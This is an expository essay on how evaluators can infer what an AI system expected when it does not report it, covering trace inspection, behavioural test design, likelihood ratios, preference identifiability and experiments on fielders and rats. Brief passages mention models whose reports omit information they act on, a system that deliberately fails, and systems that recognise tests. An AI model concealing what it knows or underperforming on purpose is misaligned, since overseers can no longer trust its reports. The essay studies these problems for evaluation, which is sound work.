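# How to tell what an AI system predicted when it does not say

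## What it means to have made an unstated prediction

An unstated prediction is one that an AI system makes but does not include in any output addressed to its evaluators. A robot that slows down before a blind corner may expect someone to come round it. A chess program that retreats a bishop may expect an attack on that bishop. Neither system reports an expectation, and either could have behaved the same way without one, so an evaluator has to find out indirectly what the system expected.

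*Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) describes this difficulty and suggests two remedies. The first is to put the system in a situation where a correct prediction would probably lead it to act differently than an incorrect one would, and watch what it does. The paper calls such tests "somewhat imperfect". The second requires access to the system's internals, where a trace of its operation (any record of what went on inside it) may reveal which events it expected. The paper is about evaluation in general, so it gives these remedies only three sentences and does not explain how to carry out either.

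Bieger and colleagues cared about predictions because they were concerned with trust. A general-purpose system will meet situations that its designers did not foresee, and tests cannot cover them all. High scores are not enough to justify trust either. By 2016 some neural networks rivalled people at recognising images, yet nonsense images easily fooled them. Bieger and colleagues therefore wanted to test whether a system understands what it deals with, and they took their account of understanding from *About Understanding*, by Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues. On that account, a system understands a phenomenon to the extent that its internal models capture the phenomenon's parts and relations completely and accurately. Four abilities count as evidence of understanding: predicting the phenomenon, achieving goals with respect to it, explaining it, and creating or recreating it, which means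 producing a model detailed enough to replicate its essential features.

Thórisson and colleagues regard prediction as the crudest of the four because it requires only correlation. A system that has learned that a falling barometer precedes rain can forecast rain without knowing what causes it, but it will fail if it tries to keep the weather dry by holding the needle up. Goal achievement is fairly easy to measure, and an evaluator can set recreation as a task. Prediction and explanation are harder to assess because the system may never output evidence of them. If a system does not explain itself, Bieger and colleagues saw no way to assess explanation except by inspecting the system's internals. For prediction, they thought behaviour might also help.

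### The content of a prediction

A year later, Bieger and Thórisson specified a format for predictions in *Evaluating Understanding*. Each item of information is a triple (V, t, S), where V is a variable, t is a time and S is the variable's state, or value, at that time. A test gives the system a set I of complete triples as input and a query set Q of triples, usually with something missing. The system returns a set of answers, each pairing a filled-in version of Q with a confidence value.

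Bieger and Thórisson work through an electronic adding circuit with delays. A simpler example is a hospital delivery robot that uses a corridor with a fire door, which a caretaker shuts at six every weekday evening. The input might be {(door, 17:50, open), (day, 17:50, weekday)}. The complete query (door, 18:00, shut) asks whether the door will be shut at six. Without the state, the query becomes (door, 18:00, ?) and asks what position the door will be in at six. A robot that could answer it might return (door, 18:00, shut) with confidence 0.9 and (door, 18:00, open) with confidence 0.1. If only the time is left out, the query asks when the door will be shut, and if only the variable is left out, it asks what will be shut at six.

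When a system answers questions about its predictions, a wrong answer does not show what went wrong. Bieger and Thórisson point out that the system may have accurate models but be unable to reason from effects back to causes, or to output more than one possibility. They advise testers to query observable variables and to supply enough input to fix a single correct value. A silent system gives no answers to score, but anyone who claims that it made a prediction still has to name the variable, the time and the value. The claim "it expected trouble" leaves out all three, so almost any later behaviour would fit it.

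Bieger and Thórisson use the word "prediction" very broadly. An AND gate is a circuit element that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and they count inferring those inputs from an output of 1 as a prediction, although the inference runs backwards in time. Usage in brain science is also loose. *The origins of time*, a review of research on infants, notes that authors often use "prediction", "expectation" and "anticipation" interchangeably. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* reserves "anticipation" for future events, because in the theory of predictive coding the brain mostly "predicts" its current sensations. Brette (2026) makes a similar distinction in his title, *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*.

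Unstated predictions are about events that the system has not yet observed, though they may already have happened. For example, a face-down playing card has a fixed value, but a system can still predict what it will see when someone turns the card over.

A prediction in this sense is a state of the system that exists before the system observes the event, specifies the event, and would have been different had the system expected something else. The last condition concerns what the system expected, not what happened. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two common principles for deciding what an internal state represents. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On the use principle, it represents whatever it causes the system's further processing and behaviour to be directed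 at. Neither principle should require the state to match the outcome every time, since a system can predict wrongly. A robot that expected a shut door has still made a prediction if the caretaker is ill and the door stays open.

### Four meanings of "the system predicted it"

The sentence "the robot predicted that the door would be shut at six" can mean that the robot stored a record of this, that an internal state specified it and guided the robot's action, that the robot was disposed to act as if it would happen, or that the robot would have concluded this from what it knew if anyone had asked. Philosophers have drawn much the same distinctions about belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes. Four hypothetical robots illustrate the differences. Each has a parcel to deliver and can take either the corridor, where it would reach the fire door just after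 six, or a longer route through a courtyard.

The logging robot has a forecasting module that writes "door shut at 18:00" to a file. The navigation software never reads the file, so the robot drives down the corridor and stops in front of a shut door. Many philosophers hold that a belief is a stored representation, but they usually add that it must be ready for use in inference and in working out means to ends. The entry in the file doesn't meet that requirement, so the robot has only a stored record.

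While choosing a route, the planning robot computes that the door will be shut when it arrives, so it goes through the courtyard and then discards the computation. An internal state specified the event and guided the action, but no record of it remains unless someone was tracing the run.

The rule-following robot has one instruction from an engineer, to use the courtyard after 17:50. Nothing inside the robot represents the door, but it acts as if the door will be shut, and to an onlooker it seems as foresighted as the planning robot. Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, call this implicit anticipation, in which well-designed reactive control makes a system behave cleverly without explicit knowledge of future consequences. They contrast it with explicit anticipation, in which current behaviour depends on an actual representation of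 the future. Some biological cases are harder to classify. Brette recounts that in cyanobacteria the chromosome loosens shortly before dawn, so that genes are ready for use when daylight comes. A circadian rhythm drives the change. One could argue that the phase of this internal clock specifies dawn in a weak sense, or that the cell merely has a timetable built into its chemistry.

The last robot, the uninformed one, knows that the door shuts ten minutes before the cleaners start and that the cleaners start at 18:10. It has never put the two facts together, and it takes the corridor. If anyone had asked when the door shuts, it would have answered correctly at once. Philosophers call this implicit belief. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes, without having stored the thought, that there are fewer than eleven. The usual criterion is that the content follows swiftly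 from what the person explicitly believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this criterion is weak because swiftness comes in degrees. If even very slow derivations counted, a program that holds the rules of chess would have predicted every forced win on the board.

The robots differ in what an evaluator would find, supposing that each had some means of answering a question:

| Robot | Takes the courtyard | Trace specifies the shut door beforehand | Answers correctly if asked |
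|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-following | Yes | No | No |
| Uninformed | No | No | Yes |

Watching only the route would group the planning robot with the rule-following one and miss the logging robot's prediction. Reading only a trace would group the planning robot with the logging one, whose forecast affected nothing. Both methods would correctly find no prediction in the uninformed robot, because no state specifying the shut door existed until somebody asked. An answer given on request is therefore weak evidence of what a system expected beforehand, since the question may have caused the system to work out the prediction for the first time.

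If a prediction is a prior state that specifies the event, the logging and planning robots made predictions and the other two did not. Some philosophers would resist this verdict on the rule-following robot, but two accounts of belief give reasons to accept it. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed, overall, to act and react as though it were true. The rule-following robot's disposition covers only one case. It would show no surprise at an open door, and it would still take the courtyard if someone told it that the door was staying open all night. Interpretationists tie belief to whether an observer can usefully interpret behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that Daniel Dennett and others require talk of beliefs to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. A single line of instructions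 already explains this robot completely.

If a machine acted appropriately across hundreds of varied situations involving doors, a dispositionalist would have good reason to say that it has expectations about doors, whether or not it stated them. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that many dispositionalist and interpretationist theories attribute beliefs even to systems that produce no natural language.

None of this requires first deciding whether machines have minds. Chalmers proposes the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for a category broad enough to include a thermostat's representation that the temperature is 60 degrees. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from standing ones. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and standing ones would be in the learned weights. The planning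 robot's computation is an active attitude. The uninformed robot has standing knowledge of two facts but has not used them to form an active judgment about the door.

### Forecasts and plans

A forecast specifies an event outside the system, such as a door shutting. A plan specifies something the system itself will do or output, such as its next turn or the last word of the sentence it is writing. Both are states that exist before the events they specify, and an evaluator who reads either one from a trace will often find that it matches what happens. A match means less for a plan, because the plan helps bring about what it specifies. A program that has already selected the last word of its sentence will usually write that word, and doing so requires no information about the outside world.

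Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so a false belief is a mistake, while an unfulfilled desire is not a mistake in the same way. If the fire door stays open, the robot's forecast was wrong. If someone blocks the robot's turn into the courtyard, its plan has failed but was not false.

Chalmers notes that an AI system believing a war has occurred is very different from its having a war as its goal. He suggests building systems that log another system's attitudes over time, and his short example of such a log, for a chess program, records goals and judgments separately. The program has the goal of winning, judges with credence (degree of belief) 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. The prediction is in the judgment about how the game will go if the program makes the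 move. An evaluator who found only the state specifying the queen's move would have found an intention.

Prediction and intention are often linked in practice. Psychological research reviewed by Butz and colleagues suggests that people have an image of the goal before they begin an action and that this image triggers the action, so a representation of the future can be part of what produces an action. In AERA, a learning system described by Thórisson and colleagues, the same causal models produce predictions when run forward from the present and plans when run backward from a goal. A plan is therefore more direct evidence of intention than of foresight, but it gives an evaluator a reason to look for a forecast behind it, as when a robot chooses a detour that would be pointless unless a door were about to shut.

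### Black-box and white-box testing

Black-box testing examines only a system's inputs, its outputs and the consequences of those outputs. White-box testing also examines its internals. Bieger and colleagues thought black-box testing was usually preferable for fair comparisons between different systems, such as people and machines, and white-box testing was informative for debugging, finding weak points and assessing understanding. Inferring an unstated prediction from a system's behaviour is a black-box test, while reading a trace is a white-box test.

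Behaviour is evidence of a prediction only if we also assume something about the system's goals. This was a standard objection to older attempts to define belief by behaviour. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think that the umbrella will help. A robot that expects the fire door to shut may still take the corridor if its charging station is there, and one that has no expectation about the door may go through the courtyard to map it. Thórisson and Kremelberg similarly argue in *Do Machines Understand?* that performing a task does not prove that a system understands it, and that failure may have causes unrelated to understanding. It can also be hard to tell when a system made a prediction. Butz and colleagues note that behaviour alone often does not reveal whether a system is planning now or acting on the results of simulations that it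 ran earlier.

White-box testing avoids that inference from action to expectation, but the evaluator must then work out what the internal states represent. A line in a log may be easy to read, but a neural network's activations are unlabelled. Bieger and colleagues warned that even systems built from explicit symbols can be hard to interpret, because the symbols may be unlabelled or each decision may involve an overwhelming number of models. Chalmers observes that researchers can know an AI system's algorithm almost completely, far better than anyone knows a human brain, but don't yet have a complete theory for working out from such facts what the system believes or wants.

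## Building a situation that separates predictions

The behavioural test that Bieger and colleagues proposed needs a situation in which a system that expects an event acts differently from one that does not. Call the event E, the system's goal G, and the two actions A and B. An evaluator who sees the system do A and concludes that it expected E relies on this argument:

1. The system wants G.
2. It can do both A and B.
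3. It would do A if it expected E, and B if it did not.
4. It did A.
5. So it probably expected E.

Suppose a hospital robot is approaching a blind corner. Its goal (G) is to deliver a parcel quickly without hitting anyone, and the evaluator wants to know whether it predicts that somebody will come round the corner in the next few seconds (E). The robot can wait (A) or drive on (B). If it waits, the evaluator concludes that it probably expected somebody. The conclusion is only probable because any of the four premises may be false.

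### How the argument can fail

The system may not be pursuing G. The robot at the corner, for example, may be waiting because its battery is low. Bieger and colleagues imagine leaving a child in a room with a multiple-choice intelligence test. The child may answer the questions, tick boxes to make a pleasing pattern, or ignore the sheet. They think an evaluator can never be sure of a system's motivation, although incentives can make the system more likely to attempt the task.

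The system may also be unable to take one of the actions. If the robot's brakes engage automatically near corners, it will wait there regardless of what it expects. The evaluator should therefore have seen the robot both wait and drive on at corners before inferring a prediction from either action.

A system can have the right expectation and still not act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b move through a text maze, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A move into a wall left it where it was. The researchers also asked the model about the same situations in separate queries. In three cases they describe, the model chose a direction but correctly reported in the separate query that it was blocked. An evaluator who saw only the moves would have concluded that the model expected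 a clear path. However, the model may have worked out only when asked that the way was blocked, so these cases are not conclusive.

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure such mismatches over 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's beliefs from its activations and its preferences from its choices, and calculated how much value each action lost compared with the best action under those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first, which suggests that evaluators should let a system reason before they treat its action as a sign of what it expects. But the preference estimates were poor. They correctly predicted 29.2% of new actions without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. Some of the apparent mismatch may come from errors in these estimates.

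The system may also do A when it does not expect E. The robot may wait at every corner out of habit or because of a fixed rule, and ruling that out takes further tests. A single action may also be due to chance, because language models usually choose their output partly at random, as Okcu and colleagues' model did.

### A circuit with a delay

Bieger and Thórisson's adding circuit is a good starting point for building a situation in which different predictions lead to different actions. The circuit's output X takes the value of an internal signal U after a delay. The AI system has to make X equal 1 before step 10, and it can work backwards to do so. For X to be 1 at a given time, U must be 1 one delay earlier, so the system must set the inputs it controls even earlier. It doesn't control one of the inputs and has to adjust to the value it observes there.

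Bieger and Thórisson designed this as a test of achieving goals, and they tell the system all the delays. A test of prediction should withhold the delay, so the system has to rely on what it learned from watching the circuit. Bieger and Thórisson give no figures, so this example assumes that the true delay is 4 steps and, for simplicity, that the system controls U directly.

To separate these predictions, the evaluator can require X to become 1 at exactly step 9, instead of before step 10. A system that expects a delay of d then sends its signal at step 9 − d, so the evaluator can work out d from the time of the signal. A system that expects a delay of 4 sends it at step 5, and X becomes 1 on time, while a system that expects a delay of 2 sends it at step 7, and X becomes 1 at step 11, two steps late. Under the "before step 10" deadline, a system could send its signal at step 0, make X equal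 1 at step 4, and succeed whether it expected a delay of 2, 4 or 9.

The rules must also limit the system to one signal lasting one step. If it could hold U at 1 throughout the run, X would be 1 at step 9 for any delay up to 9, and the system could succeed without expecting any particular delay.

*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues that AI agents need tests of behaviour as well as performance, and describes this kind of problem formally. A score fails to identify a property if two agents can get the same score but differ in that property. A behavioural test adds a measurement that differs whenever the property differs. Success before step 10 does not identify the expected delay, but the time of the signal does under the stricter rule, provided that the system wants X to be 1 at step 9 and acts on its expectation.

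### Systems that predict nothing

"The system did not expect E" can mean that the robot expected the corner to stay clear or that it had no expectation about the corner. If the robot can only wait or drive on, it must choose one even when it has no expectation, and the evaluator will wrongly record a prediction. The circuit has the same problem if the evaluator looks at a single run. A system that picks one of steps 0 to 9 at random will send at step 5 in a tenth of its runs and appear to know the delay.

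A good design therefore produces different behaviour from a system that predicts correctly, one that predicts incorrectly and one that makes no prediction. In the circuit, the evaluator can do this by changing the step at which X must be 1. The table gives the step at which each system sends its signal.

| System | X must be 1 at step 9 | At step 12 | At step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a delay of 4 (correct) | 5 | 8 | 11 |
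| Expects a delay of 2 (incorrect) | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Expects nothing, sends at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expects nothing, picks a step at random | Any | Any | Any |

If the target moves later, a system with an expectation sends later by the same number of steps, while a system without one does not. The exception is a system with a built-in rule to send four steps before the target, which would match the top row without predicting anything.

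The evaluator could also add a third action that is useful mainly to a system without an expectation. For example, the system could be allowed to send a trial signal and time it before the real attempt, in exchange for a small penalty. A system that is confident about the delay has no reason to accept the penalty. In the robot's case, the third action could be creeping forward to look round the corner. A system with a weak expectation might also check, so taking the third action doesn't prove that the system had no prediction.

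### How much a few trials show

One wait at a corner is weak evidence, but repeated waits can together be stronger evidence. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose that the robot waits with probability 0.8 when it expects somebody and 0.2 when it does not. Each wait then favours expectation by 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Each time it drives on, the evidence goes the other way by the same factor. If the robot waits four times in five independent trials, the ratio is:

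(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 4³ = 64

The evidence favours expectation by 64 to 1. The evaluator's confidence should also depend on how plausible expectation was beforehand. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of expectation is now 64/65, or about 98%. If the odds of expectation were 1 to 100, they are now 64 to 100, and the probability is about 39%.

A rival hypothesis is that the robot is generally cautious and waits at 80% of corners, whatever it expects. The five results are as probable under this hypothesis as under the hypothesis that the robot acts on its expectations, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. If all three hypotheses began as equally likely, these two each end at just under 50%. A thousand more trials at the same corner would not separate them. The evaluator needs to test the robot at a corner where it has reason to expect nobody.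 If it drives on in four of five trials there, the evidence favours a robot that acts on its expectations over a generally cautious one by 64 to 1.

The calculation also requires independent trials. A program with no randomness always does the same thing in the same situation, so five identical runs count as one observation and give a ratio of 4.

The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 can come from a model of how the agent chooses actions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a common one, in which an agent's action depends on both its belief and its goal. The agent is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that it usually picks the better action and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With two actions, the probability of waiting is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much better waiting seems to the agent than driving on, and β is how reliably the agent picks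 the better action. If βΔ is 1.39 when the robot expects somebody and −1.39 when it does not, the probabilities of waiting are 0.8 and 0.2.

Small errors in these probabilities can change how strong the evidence is. If the true probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, four waits in five trials would favour the hypothesis that the robot expected somebody by only 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. Evaluators should measure the probabilities where they can, for example on trials where they tell the robot whether somebody is coming.

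### One action, many beliefs and goals

These calculations assume that the evaluator knows what the system wants. Suppose the system in the circuit sends its signal at step 7. It may want X to be 1 at step 9 and expect a delay of 2, or want X to be 1 at step 11 and expect a delay of 4. It may even know the delay and want to fail. The time of the signal gives only the difference between the target step and the expected delay, so the evaluator cannot work out either from it alone.

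Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

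Imagine a system that always sends its signal at the right time. At least four explanations fit:

- It wants X to be 1 on time and plans well.
- It wants nothing and sends at those times regardless.
- It wants to send at those times for its own sake.
- It wants X not to be 1 on time, and plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what would help.

Most people would choose the explanation in which the agent plans well, perhaps because it seems simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not justify this choice. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Explanations in which the agent wants nothing, or values its own moves, are among the shortest, because a short program can build them from a description of the behaviour. The perverse explanation is about as short as the sensible one, since it only reverses both the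 goal and the planning. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable programming language for these results, and they argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer than the shortest ones.

To solve the problem, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about the agent's goals or rationality. More observation cannot supply these, because the proof holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

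Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start with much stronger assumptions. Their agent always chooses what it believes will best serve a goal that the observer knows, and it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment. Even so, its behaviour there may not reveal what it would expect elsewhere. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, labelled 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors then consider using it for patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level. Two models of how the disease works fit everything seen in training. Working through them gives these rates of good outcomes:

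| Treatment | In training, under both models | With the second drug, under model M | With the second drug, under model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

In training, an AI would choose treatment 1 whether it had model M or model N. With the second drug, it would choose treatment 1 with M and treatment 0 with N. Across all the models that fit the training data, the AI could consider treatment 1 better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

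This example also shows which situation a tester should build. Putting the AI in charge of patients on the second drug would distinguish M from N, because the models predict different outcomes for those patients and recommend different treatments. If the AI chose treatment 0, it could not have model M, though it might have some model other than N.

Bellot and colleagues also show that correct predictions in more environments narrow the range of possible world models. Armstrong and Mindermann found that observing more environments does not necessarily help. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the observer knows. Each new situation can rule out some beliefs if the observer knows the agent's goal and competence, but if the observer knows neither, a different goal or a new kind of irrationality can always explain the result. In their own framework, Bellot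 and colleagues similarly conclude that if the observer knows nothing about what the agent wants, the agent's behaviour in training does not limit what it might prefer in a new environment.

### Fixing the goal and varying the expectation

Evaluators can often avoid most of this ambiguity by giving the AI system a goal. Bieger and colleagues explain that an evaluator can either assume the system has the right goal and treat departures from a good solution as gaps in its knowledge, or assume the system is competent and infer its goal from its behaviour. A test of prediction should take the first approach, and the evaluator should try to make the assumption true by instructing or training the system to pursue that goal.

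*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning that infer preferences from sequences of choices. These methods describe a decision problem by its rewards, the probabilities of what follows each action, and how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. They then search for rewards that would make the observed choices rational. A test of prediction infers the probabilities instead, so it has to fix both the rewards and the weight given to later ones. Otherwise, a robot that expects somebody may still drive on because it gives little weight to a collision a few seconds away. Chess is one of Rawat and Rust's examples of a task with a known reward: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

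A system may not adopt the goal it is given. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the intended measurement. If that notion agrees with the measurement at least 90% of the time when the measurement indicates health, the range of possible preferences in their example widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.64, 0.82]. An imperfect match between the intended and actual goals therefore weakens the inference without making it worthless.

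The evaluator can check the system's goal with control trials in which its expectation is not in doubt. In the circuit, the evaluator would tell the system that the delay is 4 and that X must be 1 at step 9. If the system sends at step 5, it has probably understood the target, can send on time and acts on what it believes about the delay. If it sends at step 6, it may be aiming for step 10. Without the control trial, the evaluator would have concluded that the system expected a delay of 3.

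Only the system's expectation should vary. One way to do this is to train two copies of a system identically, except that one sees circuits with a delay of 2 and the other sees circuits with a delay of 4. If the first copy then sends at step 7 and the second at step 5 on the same test, a difference in goals is an unlikely explanation, unless the training also changed their goals. Cherep and colleagues describe a similar approach for studying shopping agents. Their software alters web pages before the agent sees them, so researchers can change a product's price or rating and check whether the agent's choice changes.

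One successful test still might not justify attributing an expectation to the system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests asking whether the attribution helps an observer predict what the system will do in new circumstances. For questions about whether something is true, a single number representing the system's belief should be enough to reconstruct its various responses reasonably well. Similarly, if an expected delay of 4 in the circuit explains when the system sends for a target of step 9, the same delay should also explain when the system sends for targets of steps 12 and 15.

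A system's behaviour can also reveal an expectation that it leaves out of its answers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares a model's reported probability of some state with its action and with the true state, which the model has not seen. If the report reflects all the relevant information the model has, its actions should be unrelated to the true state among cases with the same reported probability. Suppose a model reports a 50% chance of rain every day but recommends an umbrella mostly on days when it later rains. If it is acting rationally, it has information about the weather that it does not report. Passing this test proves little on its own, since a model that recommends an umbrella every day would also pass.

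### A design checklist

1. Write down the expected event as a variable, a time and a value, such as "the delay before X is 4 steps".
2. List what the system would do if it predicted correctly, predicted incorrectly or made no prediction. Change the task if any two of these lead to the same action.
3. Look for ways to succeed without the prediction, such as acting early, repeating an action or holding a signal on. Change the rules to prevent them.
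4. Give the system its goal by instruction or training, and make the costs of delay and error clear.
5. Run control trials in which the system already has the relevant information. Continue only if it can perform every action and chooses the appropriate one.
6. Change what the system has reason to expect, and keep the goal, the instructions and the available actions the same.
7. List rival explanations, including habits, fixed rules and recognition that this is a test. Include a situation in which each rival leads to different behaviour from the supposed prediction.
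8. Before the main trials, estimate how likely each action is under each hypothesis, and decide how many independent trials to run.
9. Report the likelihood ratio against each rival separately, and recalculate it with less favourable probabilities.

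## Telling a prediction from a reaction or a habit

A system that predicts nothing may follow a reactive strategy, responding only to its present situation, as the rule-following robot did when it took the courtyard after 17:50. It may also act from habit, repeating an action because it brought a reward in the same situation before, regardless of what it would bring now. Psychologists have spent decades designing experiments to distinguish foresight from reactions and habits in people and rats, and AI researchers have borrowed several of them.

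### Catching a fly ball

A baseball fielder who runs to the spot where a fly ball comes down may have predicted that spot, or may have got there by watching how fast the ball rises in their field of view.

Suppose the ball leaves the bat at eye height with upward speed u and horizontal speed v, and ignore air drag. After t seconds its height above eye level is ut − gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². It returns to eye height at time T = 2u/g. Substituting u = gT/2 gives a height of gt(T − t)/2. For a fielder who is standing where the ball will land, its horizontal distance is v(T − t). The tangent of its elevation angle α is the height divided by the distance:

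tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] / [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v)

The tangent therefore rises at the constant rate g/(2v). At a horizontal speed of 20 m/s, the rate is 0.245 per second. For fielders standing anywhere else, the rate changes during the flight. The table gives the tangent for a ball that travels at this speed, stays up for four seconds and lands 80 metres away.

| Fielder's distance from the bat | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Rate of rise |
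|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (too close) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 | Speeds up |
| 80 m (landing place) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 | Constant |
| 90 m (too far) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 | Slows down |

*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* says that the ball will fly over the fielder if the tangent of its elevation angle rises at an increasing rate, and will land in front if the rise slows down. The fielder can run backwards or forwards to cancel the change. This works because when the tangent rises at any steady rate c, the distance between fielder and ball equals the ball's height above eye level divided by ct, where t is the time since the ball was hit. As the ball drops to eye level, its height shrinks to zero but ct does not, so the distance must too. The fielder meets the ball without representing where it will land.

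Researchers call this rule the Chapman strategy. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers adjusted their running speed so that the rate stayed nearly constant. Other researchers have favoured forecasting as the explanation. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (2014) recounts a claim that skilled outfielders like Willie Mays can tell from the first part of the flight where and when to meet the ball, so they need not keep watching it.

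Hiding the ball in mid-flight should separate the two strategies. A fielder who has forecast the landing place can still run there, while one who relies on the changing angle has nothing left to respond to. But the second fielder might still reach the ball by continuing at the same speed. In the example above, a fielder who starts 90 metres away and follows the rule perfectly runs forward at a steady 2.5 m/s. If the ball vanishes after two seconds and the fielder keeps going, they will still arrive at the 80-metre mark as it lands. An evaluator could prevent this by making the fielder stand still until the ball disappears. The fielder would then have no running speed to maintain and would know only that the ball was going to land somewhere in front.

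In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) hid the ball in virtual reality for only the last tenth of its flight, less than 0.4 seconds, which was too short to tell the running strategies apart. Their changes to gravity were more informative. They set it at normal strength, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. Forecasting the flight time as 2u/g requires a value for gravity, but the Chapman strategy does not. A person who assumed normal gravity when it was 10% stronger would expect the ball to stay up 10% longer than it did.

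The balls came from 40 metres away and landed three metres from where the participants started. Running paths changed with gravity across the eleven participants whose data the researchers used. A model that kept updating a forecast reproduced this change, but a model based on the constant-rate rule did not, even when the researchers gave it more adjustable parameters. Under normal gravity, the two models produced nearly identical paths. The forecasting model fitted best with weights of 0.192 for normal gravity and 0.808 for simulated gravity, so people seem to have relied mostly on the gravity they saw.

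These results favour forecasting, but the researchers compared only one version of each strategy. They also told participants to head for the expected landing place once the ball had vanished, which may have encouraged them to forecast. People may use different methods for different decisions. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not use the constant-rate rule to judge whether they can catch a ball.

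### Changing what an outcome is worth

Habits call for a different kind of test. The evaluator leaves the situation as it was and changes the worth of the outcome. This is called outcome revaluation, or devaluation if the worth falls, and it has three steps:

1. Train the subject to perform an action that brings a particular outcome.
2. Somewhere else, where the action is not available, change how much the subject wants that outcome.
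3. Return the subject to the original situation and let it act, but withhold the outcome.

A subject that expects the action to bring the outcome should change its behaviour at once. If the action is a habit, the subject should carry on as before, because it has never experienced the action leading to anything bad.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. The rats also received a second type, which did not depend on pressing. The researchers then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had worked for and the control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving any food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. A general loss of appetite could not explain the difference, because both groups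 had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately in the same session.

Withholding the food in the final test is essential. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed a lever as much as other rats did when no pellets came, but less once pressing produced pellets again. An experimenter who had run only the second test could have mistaken what the rats learned during that test for foresight.

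A better outcome can also reveal what rats have learned. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and one found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that from day 12 onwards, the third group did as well as the group that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it. This is called latent learning. A habit built by food alone cannot easily explain the third group's improvement, since before day 12 those rats had found food only once, compared with eleven times for the first group. But the unfed rats had improved a little before day 11, so something other than food, perhaps getting out of the maze, may have rewarded them.

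An evaluator who tested the third group on day 10 would have found little sign that they knew the way. A test of foresight therefore needs to give the subject enough reason to use its prediction.

#### Making habits on purpose

If long training turns actions into habits, evaluators could create a habit and check that their test detects it. Adams did this with rats in 1982. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less once the food was devalued, but after 500 they did not. Creating habits this way has proved much harder in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students learned to respond to signals by pressing a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. Some practiced twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so one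 of the pedals no longer had any use. If long practice had created a habit, the students who practiced more should have pressed that pedal more, but the experiment found no such effect.

Two of de Wit and colleagues' other attempts repeated a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, the one published success in people. In that study, participants trained for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those trained for one day pressed less. Two later research groups also failed to replicate the difference, but found that many participants kept pressing after just one day. They suggested that the task creates habits very quickly.

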